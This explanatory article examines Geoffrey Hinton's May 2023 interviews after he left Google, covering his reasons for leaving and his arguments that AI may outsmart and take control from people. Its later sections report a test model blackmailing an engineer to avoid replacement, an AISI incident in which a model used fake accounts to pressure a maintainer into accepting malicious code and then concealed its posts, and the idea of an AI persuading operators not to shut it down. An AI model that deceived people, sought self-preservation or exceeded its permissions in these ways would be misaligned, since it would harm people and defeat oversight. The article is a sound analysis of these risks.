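# Geoffrey Hinton's broadcast interviews after leaving Google, May 2023

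## Which interviews did Hinton give, and why did he leave Google?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). On 1 May 2023 the public learned that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for ten years. Over the next four weeks Hinton, then 75, told a series of broadcasters that AI could become more intelligent than people and take control from them. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Journalists call him the "godfather of AI". By the end of 2023 he had received more than a thousand interview requests, according to Toronto Life's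 *Rage Against the Machine* (2023).

A neural network is a computer system that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that store what the network has learned. Data such as the pixels of a photograph pass through layers of units to produce an answer. A correction then travels back through the layers, strengthening the connections that led to a right answer and weakening those that led to a wrong one. Most current systems use a version of this procedure called backpropagation, on which Hinton published a famous paper in 1986. People write the procedure, which then sets the weights. "What we did was we designed the learning algorithm," Hinton said on *60 Minutes* in October 2023, likening this to designing the principle of evolution (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise,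 risks*, 2023).

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Bard, is a program that converses in ordinary language. It uses a large neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. Hinton illustrated learning by prediction in a 2025 podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). A listener who hears "fish and chips" learns almost nothing from the last word, he explained, but one who hears "fish and cucumber" has to adjust more. He was describing brains and called the model simplistic, but artificial networks also learn by raising and lowering connection strengths.

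### The interviews of May 2023

Cade Metz of the *New York Times*, who had interviewed Hinton, broke the news on Monday 1 May. The broadcast interviews came in this order:

- 1 May, BBC. Hinton gave a filmed interview on the day of the news. The written version, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, gives no interviewer's name. It covers what chatbots can already do, the "bad actors" he had mentioned to the *Times*, and whether development should stop.
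- 2 May, CNN. Jake Tapper interviewed him live for a few minutes, as the transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) records. Tapper asked how AI could kill people, what regulation should look like and whether technology companies could be part of the solution.
- 3 May, CBC Radio. Nil Köksal spoke to him on *As It Happens*. The date comes from a weak source, WebJosh's *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover*, which is a repost of a news analysis.
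- 5 May, *PBS NewsHour*. Geoff Bennett interviewed him for 8 minutes 26 seconds, with Hinton speaking from London, in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023). Bennett asked for the risks one by one, why a machine would want power, and whether talk of takeover distracts from present harms.
- 9 May, *Amanpour and Company*. Hari Sreenivasan interviewed him for just under 18 minutes, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). Sreenivasan asked how chatbots work, what had changed Hinton's mind, and why he had not signed the pause letter, the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems.
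- 27 and 28 May, NPR. Bobby Allyn made an edited report from an interview with him. Scott Simon introduced it on the Saturday, under the title that Allyn (2023) has in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*. Eric Deggans introduced what appears to be the same report on the Sunday, now Allyn's *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*.

Christiane Amanpour introduced the interview on the 9 May programme that bears her name, but Sreenivasan conducted it, so quotations from it come from Hinton's conversation with him.

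Hinton gave Tapper replies of a few sentences, while his explanations to Sreenivasan ran to a long paragraph, which makes the 9 May interview the best broadcast source for his reasoning. NPR aired six clips of his voice, one of them a sound check, with Allyn's summary in between. These differences matter when comparing his answers, because a point may be missing on CNN or NPR due to limited time or editing.

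Hinton also gave print and conference interviews in the same round. Ben Lazarus of the *Spectator* met him at his home in north London ten minutes after the *Times* story appeared, and *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) gives the fullest account of his reasons for leaving. On 3 May Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor at *MIT Technology Review*, interviewed him for the magazine's EmTech Digital conference, and the magazine later released the conversation as a podcast (MIT Technology Review, 2023). Hinton spoke by video from his home, according to Fortune (2023), though reports often describe him as appearing on stage. On 5 May he told Reuters that AI might be a "more urgent" threat than climate change (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). Amanpour opened her interview with that comparison four days later.

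### Errors in the transcripts

Most people who quote these broadcasts quote the transcripts, which are not reliable word for word. In CNN's text, which it labels a rush transcript, Hinton worries about AI "manipulating electrics", where he probably said "electorates". Tapper also brings up Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had left Google in a dispute. He refers to her as a man, and the transcript gives Hinton's reply as saying that "Tim" is a woman.

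A third error in the CNN transcript changes Hinton's argument. He is quoted as saying there are "a few examples" of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, which sounds like reassurance. He most likely said "very few", since he usually argues that such examples are rare. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that "there aren't many examples" and that the only good one he knew was a baby controlling its mother.

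PBS warns that its transcripts may contain errors. In the text of the 5 May interview, which Bennett and Cuevas published as *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Hinton says "I want you to be to be able to talk" where he evidently meant himself. In PBS's transcript of the 9 May interview, he says that PaLM, a Google chatbot, could explain why his jokes were funny, but the captions on PBS's video page have "couldn't". "Could" must be right, because he told Lazarus the same story eight days earlier and said that the model's success had shocked him.

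At the end of the interview he compares the future to fog, with a wall beyond which nobody can see. The wall is about five years away in the transcript and about 100 in the captions. Five fits much better with the "huge uncertainty" he has just described, and the 100 in the captions may come from the "100 yards" in his previous sentence. Elsewhere the captions are more accurate. The transcript has "collection strengths" for "connection strengths", and it gives chatbots "100 as much" storage capacity as the brain, where the captions correctly have a hundredth. Anyone quoting such lines should check them against the video. NPR states that the audio is the authoritative record of its report.

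### His reasons for leaving

Hinton told Lazarus that his reasons were "complicated". One was his age, and he said he was finding technical work harder because it means keeping many fine details in mind. He told the BBC, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." He also wanted to say good things about Google, and thought people would believe them more readily once he no longer worked there.

The reason that made headlines was freedom to speak, but the constraint Hinton described at Google was his own sense of what an employee owes the company. He told the BBC that he could now "just speak freely" about the dangers. When Bennett asked him on PBS News Hour what he could express now that he could not express at Google, he answered that he could have said it all there, but "if you work for a company, you tend to self-censor". He explained that he did not think it honest to take a company's money and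 then ignore its interests. Four days later Sreenivasan asked nearly the same question, and Hinton replied, "Not much, really." He described no gag or pressure from managers.

Bengio, Hinton's friend and collaborator, gave a similar account in a *Financial Times* profile, which The Irish Times ran as *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023). He said that Hinton could have stayed and spoken out but was too loyal to do it. The profile describes an example from 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a public letter against the company's work for the US military. Hinton also objected, but instead of signing he raised the matter privately with Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. He had left a job on principle before. In 1987 he gave up his post at Carnegie Mellon University and moved to Canada, partly because much of his funding came from the US military,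 according to Bengio.

Hinton said at EmTech Digital that an academic colleague had persuaded him to speak out. Toronto Life reports that Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto professor who also works at the AI company Anthropic, urged him to do so.

Hinton repeatedly denied that he had left to attack Google. On the day of the *Times* story, he complained on Twitter that Metz's article implied this, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post. On 9 May he called the idea that he left because Google was doing bad things "more or less the opposite of the truth". Praise for a former employer proves little by itself, but he gave the same account to several interviewers within nine days, and nothing in the reporting of that month contradicts it.

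Hinton praised Google's past conduct but did not expect such conduct to survive competition. At EmTech Digital he said that Google had been very responsible "to begin with", and he told Lazarus that it had been responsible "so far". He argued that Google had built chatbots early and held them back, which a company can do only while it leads. Once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had put them on the market, he said, Google "didn't have much choice" but to follow. The Decoder (2023) reports that he put it more bluntly to the *Guardian*, saying that Google had behaved as well as a company can under capitalism but in the end answers to its shareholders.

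### Did he regret his work?

The *Times* story's second theme, Hinton's regret, spread as fast as the first. Prakash (2023) put his regret over his life's work in the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, and the BBC's report repeated it. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* was more careful, following Metz in reporting that he partly regretted his work. Hinton's own words in these reports are milder. "I console myself with the normal excuse," he told the *Times*, meaning that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

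In October 2023 he appeared to say the reverse on *60 Minutes*. CBS News reported that AI's potential for good left him with no regrets. This is the programme's paraphrase, and the published text includes no quotation to support it. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* repeated it in much the same words.

Hinton had already denied regret on the day the *Times* story came out, so the contrast between the two reports, five months apart, does not show a change of heart. "I don't really have regrets," he told Lazarus, and offered the same excuse the *Times* had printed. He added that taking up the research may have turned out to be unfortunate, but it was wise at the time, when the benefits looked certain and the risks remote. Two days later he told the EmTech Digital audience much the same.

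The disagreement is mostly about what "regret" means. When Zhao (2025) asked Hinton about regret in a December 2025 interview, he distinguished guilty regret, which means doing something while knowing it is wrong. He has no regret of that kind. But in January 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he was "very sad" about what AI had become, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

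### What he was already saying at Google

Readers can check the claim "Not much, really" against a long interview that Hinton gave Brook Silva-Braga of CBS in March 2023, while still at Google. CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023) appeared on 25 March, five weeks before his resignation became public, and contains most of what he said in May. Hinton said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less". He said computers might be close to finding ways to improve themselves, and "we have to think hard about how you control that". He would say only that it was not inconceivable that AI would try to wipe out humanity. In a passage that Prakash quotes, he also criticised big for-profit companies, though not Google itself, saying they should not get to decide what is true.

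This was a long way from his earlier position, so his views had changed before he left Google. In a 2021 speech to graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, he called autonomous weapons a far more immediate danger than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off", according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*.

Hinton's tone changed between March and May. In March, according to CBS's summary, he thought the bigger issue was that AI could give a few companies or governments enormous power. By 1 May he was telling Lazarus that he saw "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity. Either an end to self-censorship or a change of mind would explain the shift. On 9 May he told Sreenivasan that he had become convinced only "a couple months ago" that digital intelligence, his term for AI that can run as identical copies on many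 machines, learns better than the brain. That was around the time of the CBS interview, so the dates don't show which explanation is right.

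## Why did he say AI would soon be smarter than people?

For about 50 years Hinton assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain. But he told Sreenivasan on PBS that he "suddenly realized" digital intelligence might be something different, and already better. He argued first that chatbots know a great deal with few connections, and then that identical models can share what they learn, which brains cannot do.

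### More knowledge in fewer connections

The brain learns by changing the strengths of about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Hinton estimated that the chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports a range of 500 billion to a trillion from his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-4, its leading model, so Hinton's figures were informed guesses.

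Yet he told Sreenivasan that such a chatbot had "thousands of times more" basic common-sense knowledge than any person. He reasoned that if it managed that with a hundredth of the storage, it must have a better way of getting information into its connections. In the 5 May interview, Bennett and Cuevas quote him inferring "a better learning algorithm than what the brain has got".

He offered no measurement to support "thousands". Hamilton's summary gave the figure as hundreds, and it was a thousand at EmTech Digital, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections would mean 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. This comparison favours the machine, because a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and recognise faces.

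The inference also leaves out how much text each learner needs. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has encountered between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much text as a child, according to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026). So if a model holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, it has learned no more per word than the person, and perhaps only a tenth as much. This comparison is rough because people also learn by looking and doing, which makes their reading seem more productive than it is.

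A fairer test trains a network on about as many words as a child hears. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) does this for several points of grammar, including binding, the rules for whom a word like "himself" can refer to. After 10 million words, the models did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. Even with 100 million words, their scores levelled off at about 75%, while children reach 90% by age six.

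Hinton's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Artificial networks pack a lot of text into a limited number of connections, but the brain seems better at learning language from few examples. Needing more examples did little to hold chatbot makers back because they could use much of the internet.

The brain also uses far less energy. Hinton told Bennett that it runs on 30 watts, while training a model takes something like a megawatt, about 33,000 times as much. *More than MACs* (2025) equates the energy used in 25 years of human life with that used to train a model with 10 billion weights, a hundredth of the size Hinton had in mind.

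According to Hamilton, Hinton argued that the criticism that networks learn slowly no longer holds, because a system like GPT-4 picks up new things very quickly once trained. Similarly, a professional physicist absorbs a new experimental finding much faster than a school student does. On this view, the fair comparison is between an educated adult and a trained model, rather than between a child and a blank network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) lends this some support. Trained networks can differ considerably from untrained ones in their inductive biases, the leanings that guide a learner from a few examples to a general rule.

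Later results favour him here. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to solve tasks in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the test's levels. But quick learning after training does not show that the model has the better learning algorithm. A physicist learns quickly because of years of study, and the model because of training on an enormous body of text, but neither fact shows which of them acquired that background more efficiently.

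### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton told Sreenivasan that the last thing to change his mind was that AI models can be copied. One model can run on 10,000 pieces of hardware, with each copy learning from different data and all of them gaining from what each one learns. He told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

He told Sreenivasan that the copies do this "just by copying the weight", which leaves out a step. If one copy overwrote another's weights with its own, the other would lose what it had learned. In the standard method, all the copies start with the same weights and each works through its own batch of text. Backpropagation then gives each copy a list of small changes, one for every weight. The machines average the lists and every copy applies the average, so all the copies still have the same weights.

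Suppose one weight is 0.50 and three copies of the model compute changes of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The average change is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three copies. It now reflects three batches of text, though each copy processed only one.

People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and a connection strength from one would mean nothing in another. They have to use language instead. Brown reports that at EmTech Digital, Hinton gave the example of passing on knowledge of quantum mechanics, which he called "a long, painful process".

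He put the speed of sentences at hundreds of bits a second and that of digital sharing at trillions. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 1,700 years at 300 bits a second and 16 seconds at a trillion bits a second. This comparison overstates the handicap of speech, since a teacher doesn't need to transmit a whole brain. A sentence can convey a lot in a few bits because of what the listener already knows. A driver who hears "the bridge is closed" receives very few bits but can change their whole route as a result.

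The BBC version also does not clearly distinguish training from use. The chatbots of 2023 did not change their weights during use, so what a user told one copy reached the others only if the company later trained on the conversation.

Pooling is still the hardest part of his case to dispute, because companies do train models this way. But it also weakens his argument from connections. He told Sreenivasan that fast sharing is "why ChatGPT can learn thousands of times more than you can". If models know so much because thousands of copies read in parallel, there is less reason to suppose they have a better learning algorithm. Pooling doesn't explain, however, how so much knowledge fits into a trillion connections.

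Hinton used experience to explain how knowing more could make AI smarter. In Brown's account, a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss. Hinton still held this view of digital minds in May 2025, when he told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that his greatest fear was that they would turn out to be "a better form of intelligence than people".

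### Do chatbots understand what they write?

Sreenivasan brought up the common description of chatbots as a kind of autocomplete. Hinton agreed "in a sense", but argued that really good autocomplete requires understanding. For instance, to finish the sentence "The capital of the country next to Portugal is", a system needs to work out that the country is Spain and that its capital is Madrid.

His evidence was PaLM's success with his jokes, which he called "a kind of litmus test" of understanding. Neither the PBS interview nor the NPR report by Allyn includes the jokes, so listeners could not judge whether the chatbot's training text might have included similar ones.

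He also described what he thought this understanding consists of. Early AI researchers expected a thinking machine to hold sentence-like expressions and derive new ones by rules. Hinton gave Sreenivasan a problem that such rules cannot solve. He asked which animals would be male and which female if all cats had to be one sex and all dogs the other. He said the question makes no biological sense, but people find it more natural to make the cats female and the dogs male. In his explanation, each idea is a big pattern of activity across many neurons, and learning has made the pattern for "cat" more like the one for "woman" than the one for "man", so the answer is obvious without any reasoning. He called the big chatbots "models of human intuition" that work the same way.

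The example makes it plausible that a network can capture associations people have never put into rules, but it does not show that a network can reason. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, does not dispute Hinton's account of chatbots but argues that he misjudged people, who often complete a thought by association without reasoning logically. If people can autocomplete without much thought, good autocomplete is weaker evidence of thinking than Hinton supposed.

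Hinton had already conceded part of this. He told the BBC that GPT-4 far outdid a person in general knowledge but was "not as good" at reasoning beyond simple cases. That gap has since narrowed considerably. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which a model would not do well by association alone. Differences from human thinking remain. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), changing a task in small ways that would not trouble a person can still disrupt a model's performance.

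Hinton used "think" in its everyday sense when he claimed that chatbots think. In his example, a chatbot starts telling him about Beyoncé, who doesn't interest him, and he realises that it thinks he is a teenage girl. If he asked, it would say yes, and he could probably find the reason in their earlier conversation. He held that "thinks" means the same here as it does for a person. In this argument, a thought is an assumption that explains behaviour, and someone who believes that thinking requires conscious experience will reject it. Hinton set sentience aside as a distraction from the question of whether machines will get smarter than people. That seems right for his purpose, since a system could outperform people whether or not it feels anything. The University of Toronto reported that in October 2023 he was still insisting that "These things do understand".

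### How soon, and how have his dates fared?

Hinton once thought that AI would not surpass people within our lifetimes, Goodyear reports in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*, the CBC article on his interview with Köksal. He told NPR he had long believed that AI with "greater general intelligence than a person" was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it was "maybe only five". In March he had told CBS "20 years or less". He told the BBC and Bennett only that it might come "soon" or "quite soon".

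In the Sreenivasan interview, Hinton described a wall of fog at about five years but gave no date for AI overtaking people. Only the forecast he gave NPR can be checked against a date, which is May 2028 if counted from the broadcast. His older view pointed to some time between 2053 and 2073.

Hinton did not say how to recognise greater general intelligence, so any check has to rely on narrower measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of tasks. Its time horizon is the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon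 was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held until May 2028, five more doublings would bring it to about 860 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that one model's horizon, estimated at about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models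 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas,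 relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

If "greater general intelligence than a person" means doing a competent employee's whole job, these public models had not reached it by November 2026. But Hinton's five years had 18 months left, and the best average Epoch reported had risen from 65% to 82% in about three weeks.

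## How did he say a smarter AI could take control?

Even if AI becomes smarter than people, it doesn't follow that it would take anything from them. On 5 May Bennett asked Hinton why a machine would want to, and got the clearest account of the takeover argument in any of the broadcasts. Hinton had given Tapper a shorter version on CNN three days earlier. Neither interview contains every step, but together they give this argument:

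1. People give an AI goals and, to make it useful, let it set subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help it reach those goals.
2. More power makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable AI will adopt getting power as a subgoal.
3. AI has learned from human writing how people manipulate one another, and a much smarter AI would be better at it than any person.
4. An AI that can get people to act for it needs no body of its own.
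5. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, so people could not count on stopping it.
6. An AI with a harmless goal could therefore gain control before anyone noticed.

Hinton told Bennett he worried that people could end up handing over power and "not have a clue what's going on", in Bennett and Cuevas's transcription.

### Why he left sentience out

Bennett asked whether wanting power would require some form of sentience. Hinton declined to discuss it and gave the example of a trip to the airport. Someone who wants to get there adopts the subgoal of finding a taxi. That step only requires working out what would help, so it doesn't depend on feelings. A chess program captures a queen in the same way, without wanting anything in the human sense.

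In the PBS transcript, he also tells Sreenivasan that people who are sure these systems aren't sentient cannot explain what they mean by "sentient". An argument that depended on sentience would get stuck on that definition.

In December 2025 Hinton told Jany Hejuan Zhao that he believes AI is already conscious, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. But he said the question was "best kept separate" from what AI agents do, so a reader can reject his view of consciousness and still accept the takeover argument.

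### Would an AI seek power?

Few people would now dispute that AI sets subgoals. Companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent that had to ask about every step wouldn't be much use. In late 2023, Hinton told Toronto Life that this was like an army, where a general orders soldiers to defeat the other side but doesn't tell them where to point each gun.

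Hinton told Bennett that an AI would notice "quite quickly" that more control helps with everything else. An AI could notice this and still not seek control, because control has to be worth the effort and risk for the goal at hand. Owning a taxi company would make a traveller surer of a ride, but nobody buys one to catch a flight, because it costs far more than it saves.

The idea is older than Hinton's interviews. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it "instrumental convergence" and argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources.

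A small example shows why this is plausible. An agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a free choice among three. With no information about the agent's preferences, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the second door is the better choice three times out of four. Most possible agents, whatever their goals, will prefer to have more options.

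The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested this reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to work out what it would be rational for agents with randomly chosen desires to do. He found a tilt towards keeping options open, leaving less to chance and preserving one's present desires. He found no general tilt towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. An agent that goes through the door with three outcomes, for example, keeps its options open without taking anything from anyone. Gallow concluded that the results support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, reached a similar verdict on the mathematical theorems about power-seeking in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

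These objections weaken the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to try to seize power, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that some goals would. An AI's desires come from training rather than a random draw. Companies train models to finish difficult tasks, which rewards getting past obstacles, but they also train them to respect limits. We need experiments to find out which training prevails in a given situation, because decision theory can't settle it.

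By 2025 Hinton could cite an experiment. He told Zhao that an AI would first adopt the subgoal of staying in existence, since otherwise it could achieve nothing else. He then described a test in which a model learned from emails that an engineer who might turn it off was having an affair, and "spontaneously" decided on blackmail. Anthropic's researchers had set the test in a fictional company and deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The test shows that a model can come up with self-preservation as a subgoal and act on it harmfully, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

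### Machiavelli, peas and cauliflower

Hinton told CNN that AI would be very good at manipulation "because it would have learned that from us". On PBS he said it had read every novel and the works of Machiavelli, the Renaissance writer on how rulers gain and keep power. He repeated the point on *60 Minutes* in October 2023, and included "all the political connivances" in what AI had read, as Fortune (2023) reported.

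Persuasion is probably easier for a chatbot to learn from reading than most skills are, because it often happens in words, which chatbots learn to produce. Reading about a skill isn't always enough to learn it, as with swimming.

To show what a large gap in intelligence could do, Hinton asked Bennett to imagine offering a two-year-old a choice of peas or cauliflower. The child feels that it has chosen and doesn't realise that it could refuse both, even though the parent hasn't lied or used force. The example explains how people could lose control to a smarter AI without noticing.

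The example has a weakness as evidence that an AI could gain power, though, because the parent already has power. Parents buy and cook the food and can lift the child out of the chair, so they would still decide what was for dinner if the trick failed. An AI that starts with only conversation has no such fallback. Hinton's later version for Toronto Life deals with this better, because the two-year-olds are in charge and an adult gets power from them by promising free candy.

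Hinton said a smarter AI could act without a body by manipulating people. "You can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself," he told Bennett. He named no one on PBS, but in the interview with Zhao he made a similar point using Donald Trump and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Hinton said Trump "just talked" and other people went. At the EmTech Digital conference, he had said more generally that an AI that couldn't pull levers could "certainly get us to pull levers", according to O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*.

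The Capitol example shows that speech can set off physical action at a distance. But the speaker was a sitting president whose followers had trusted him for years, and moving a crowd was not enough to keep him in power. Congress certified the election result within a day.

### What the persuasion experiments found

In May 2023 Hinton had little data on how persuasive chatbots were. Much larger studies have appeared since. The biggest is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and then chatted with a model that tried to change their minds. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average,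 and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

The way the models persuaded people only partly fits Hinton's picture. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Instructions to give plenty of facts and evidence worked better than instructions to use psychological techniques, so the models persuaded people more by supplying information than by using anything they might have learned from Machiavelli. But the information was often wrong. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-up, and the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less truthful too. People who change their minds because of false claims have been deceived, whether or not the system intended it.

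Real elections are harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

Hinton's argument also depends on AI changing people's actions, not just their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 15,000 people, in which talking to a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by about 20 percentage points. But the effects on opinions did not predict the effects on actions, so the large opinion studies may overstate or understate how much AI changes behaviour.

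Signing a petition takes a few seconds and breaks no rules. To take control of something important, an AI would have to persuade particular people to hand over access or money against their instructions, while colleagues watched and other advisers, perhaps other AIs, argued against it. These experiments support Hinton's claim that AI can influence people through conversation alone, but none tested whether it could do this. However, an AI could make thousands of attempts at once and need only one to succeed.

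### The software maintainer

An incident in July 2026 came closer to what Hinton had described. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

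AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unusual test conditions. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, nor had they told it to stay off the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, though the model also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Those 17 came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

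This case matches several steps of Hinton's argument. People gave the model a goal, it set its own subgoals, and one of them was to deceive a person into doing something it could not do itself. The step about power is missing, since the model was trying to solve a puzzle and nothing in AISI's account suggests that it sought control for later use. Its attempt to manipulate one careful volunteer also failed.

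One innocent explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, since it had called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the episode in a simulation and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person.

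The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. This differs from the far-sighted manipulation Hinton described in his interviews, but it may be no easier to guard against, because anyone monitoring the model's reasoning will see what looks like a sincere statement that no real person is involved.

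The replays are also limited because the maintainer in them was simulated, and a model that sensed this might behave differently towards a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did not attack at all, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

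### Could people just unplug it?

In the week of Hinton's announcement, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, objected that "we can still unplug the servers" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She added that data centres can flood or run out of water for cooling. Her larger complaint was that Hinton's warnings drew attention away from present harms.

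Hinton did not respond to Fast Company, but he answered the same objection when Toronto Life raised it a few months later. He said a superintelligent AI would "convince the guy with the kill switch not to pull it". In 2025 he told Zhao that it might say the electricity would stop working and the world would starve without AI. An AI that could only talk could therefore still protect itself. He had also told Tapper that an AI that can program will find ways round the restrictions people put on it.

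This reply assumes that the person who can switch the AI off is listening to it. A company could give the job to people who never talk to the system, or let any one of several people shut it down, so that the AI would have to convince them all. Hinton's example is also most convincing if what the AI says is true. If hospitals and power grids did depend on it, switching it off would be a disaster, and the operator could see that without being manipulated.

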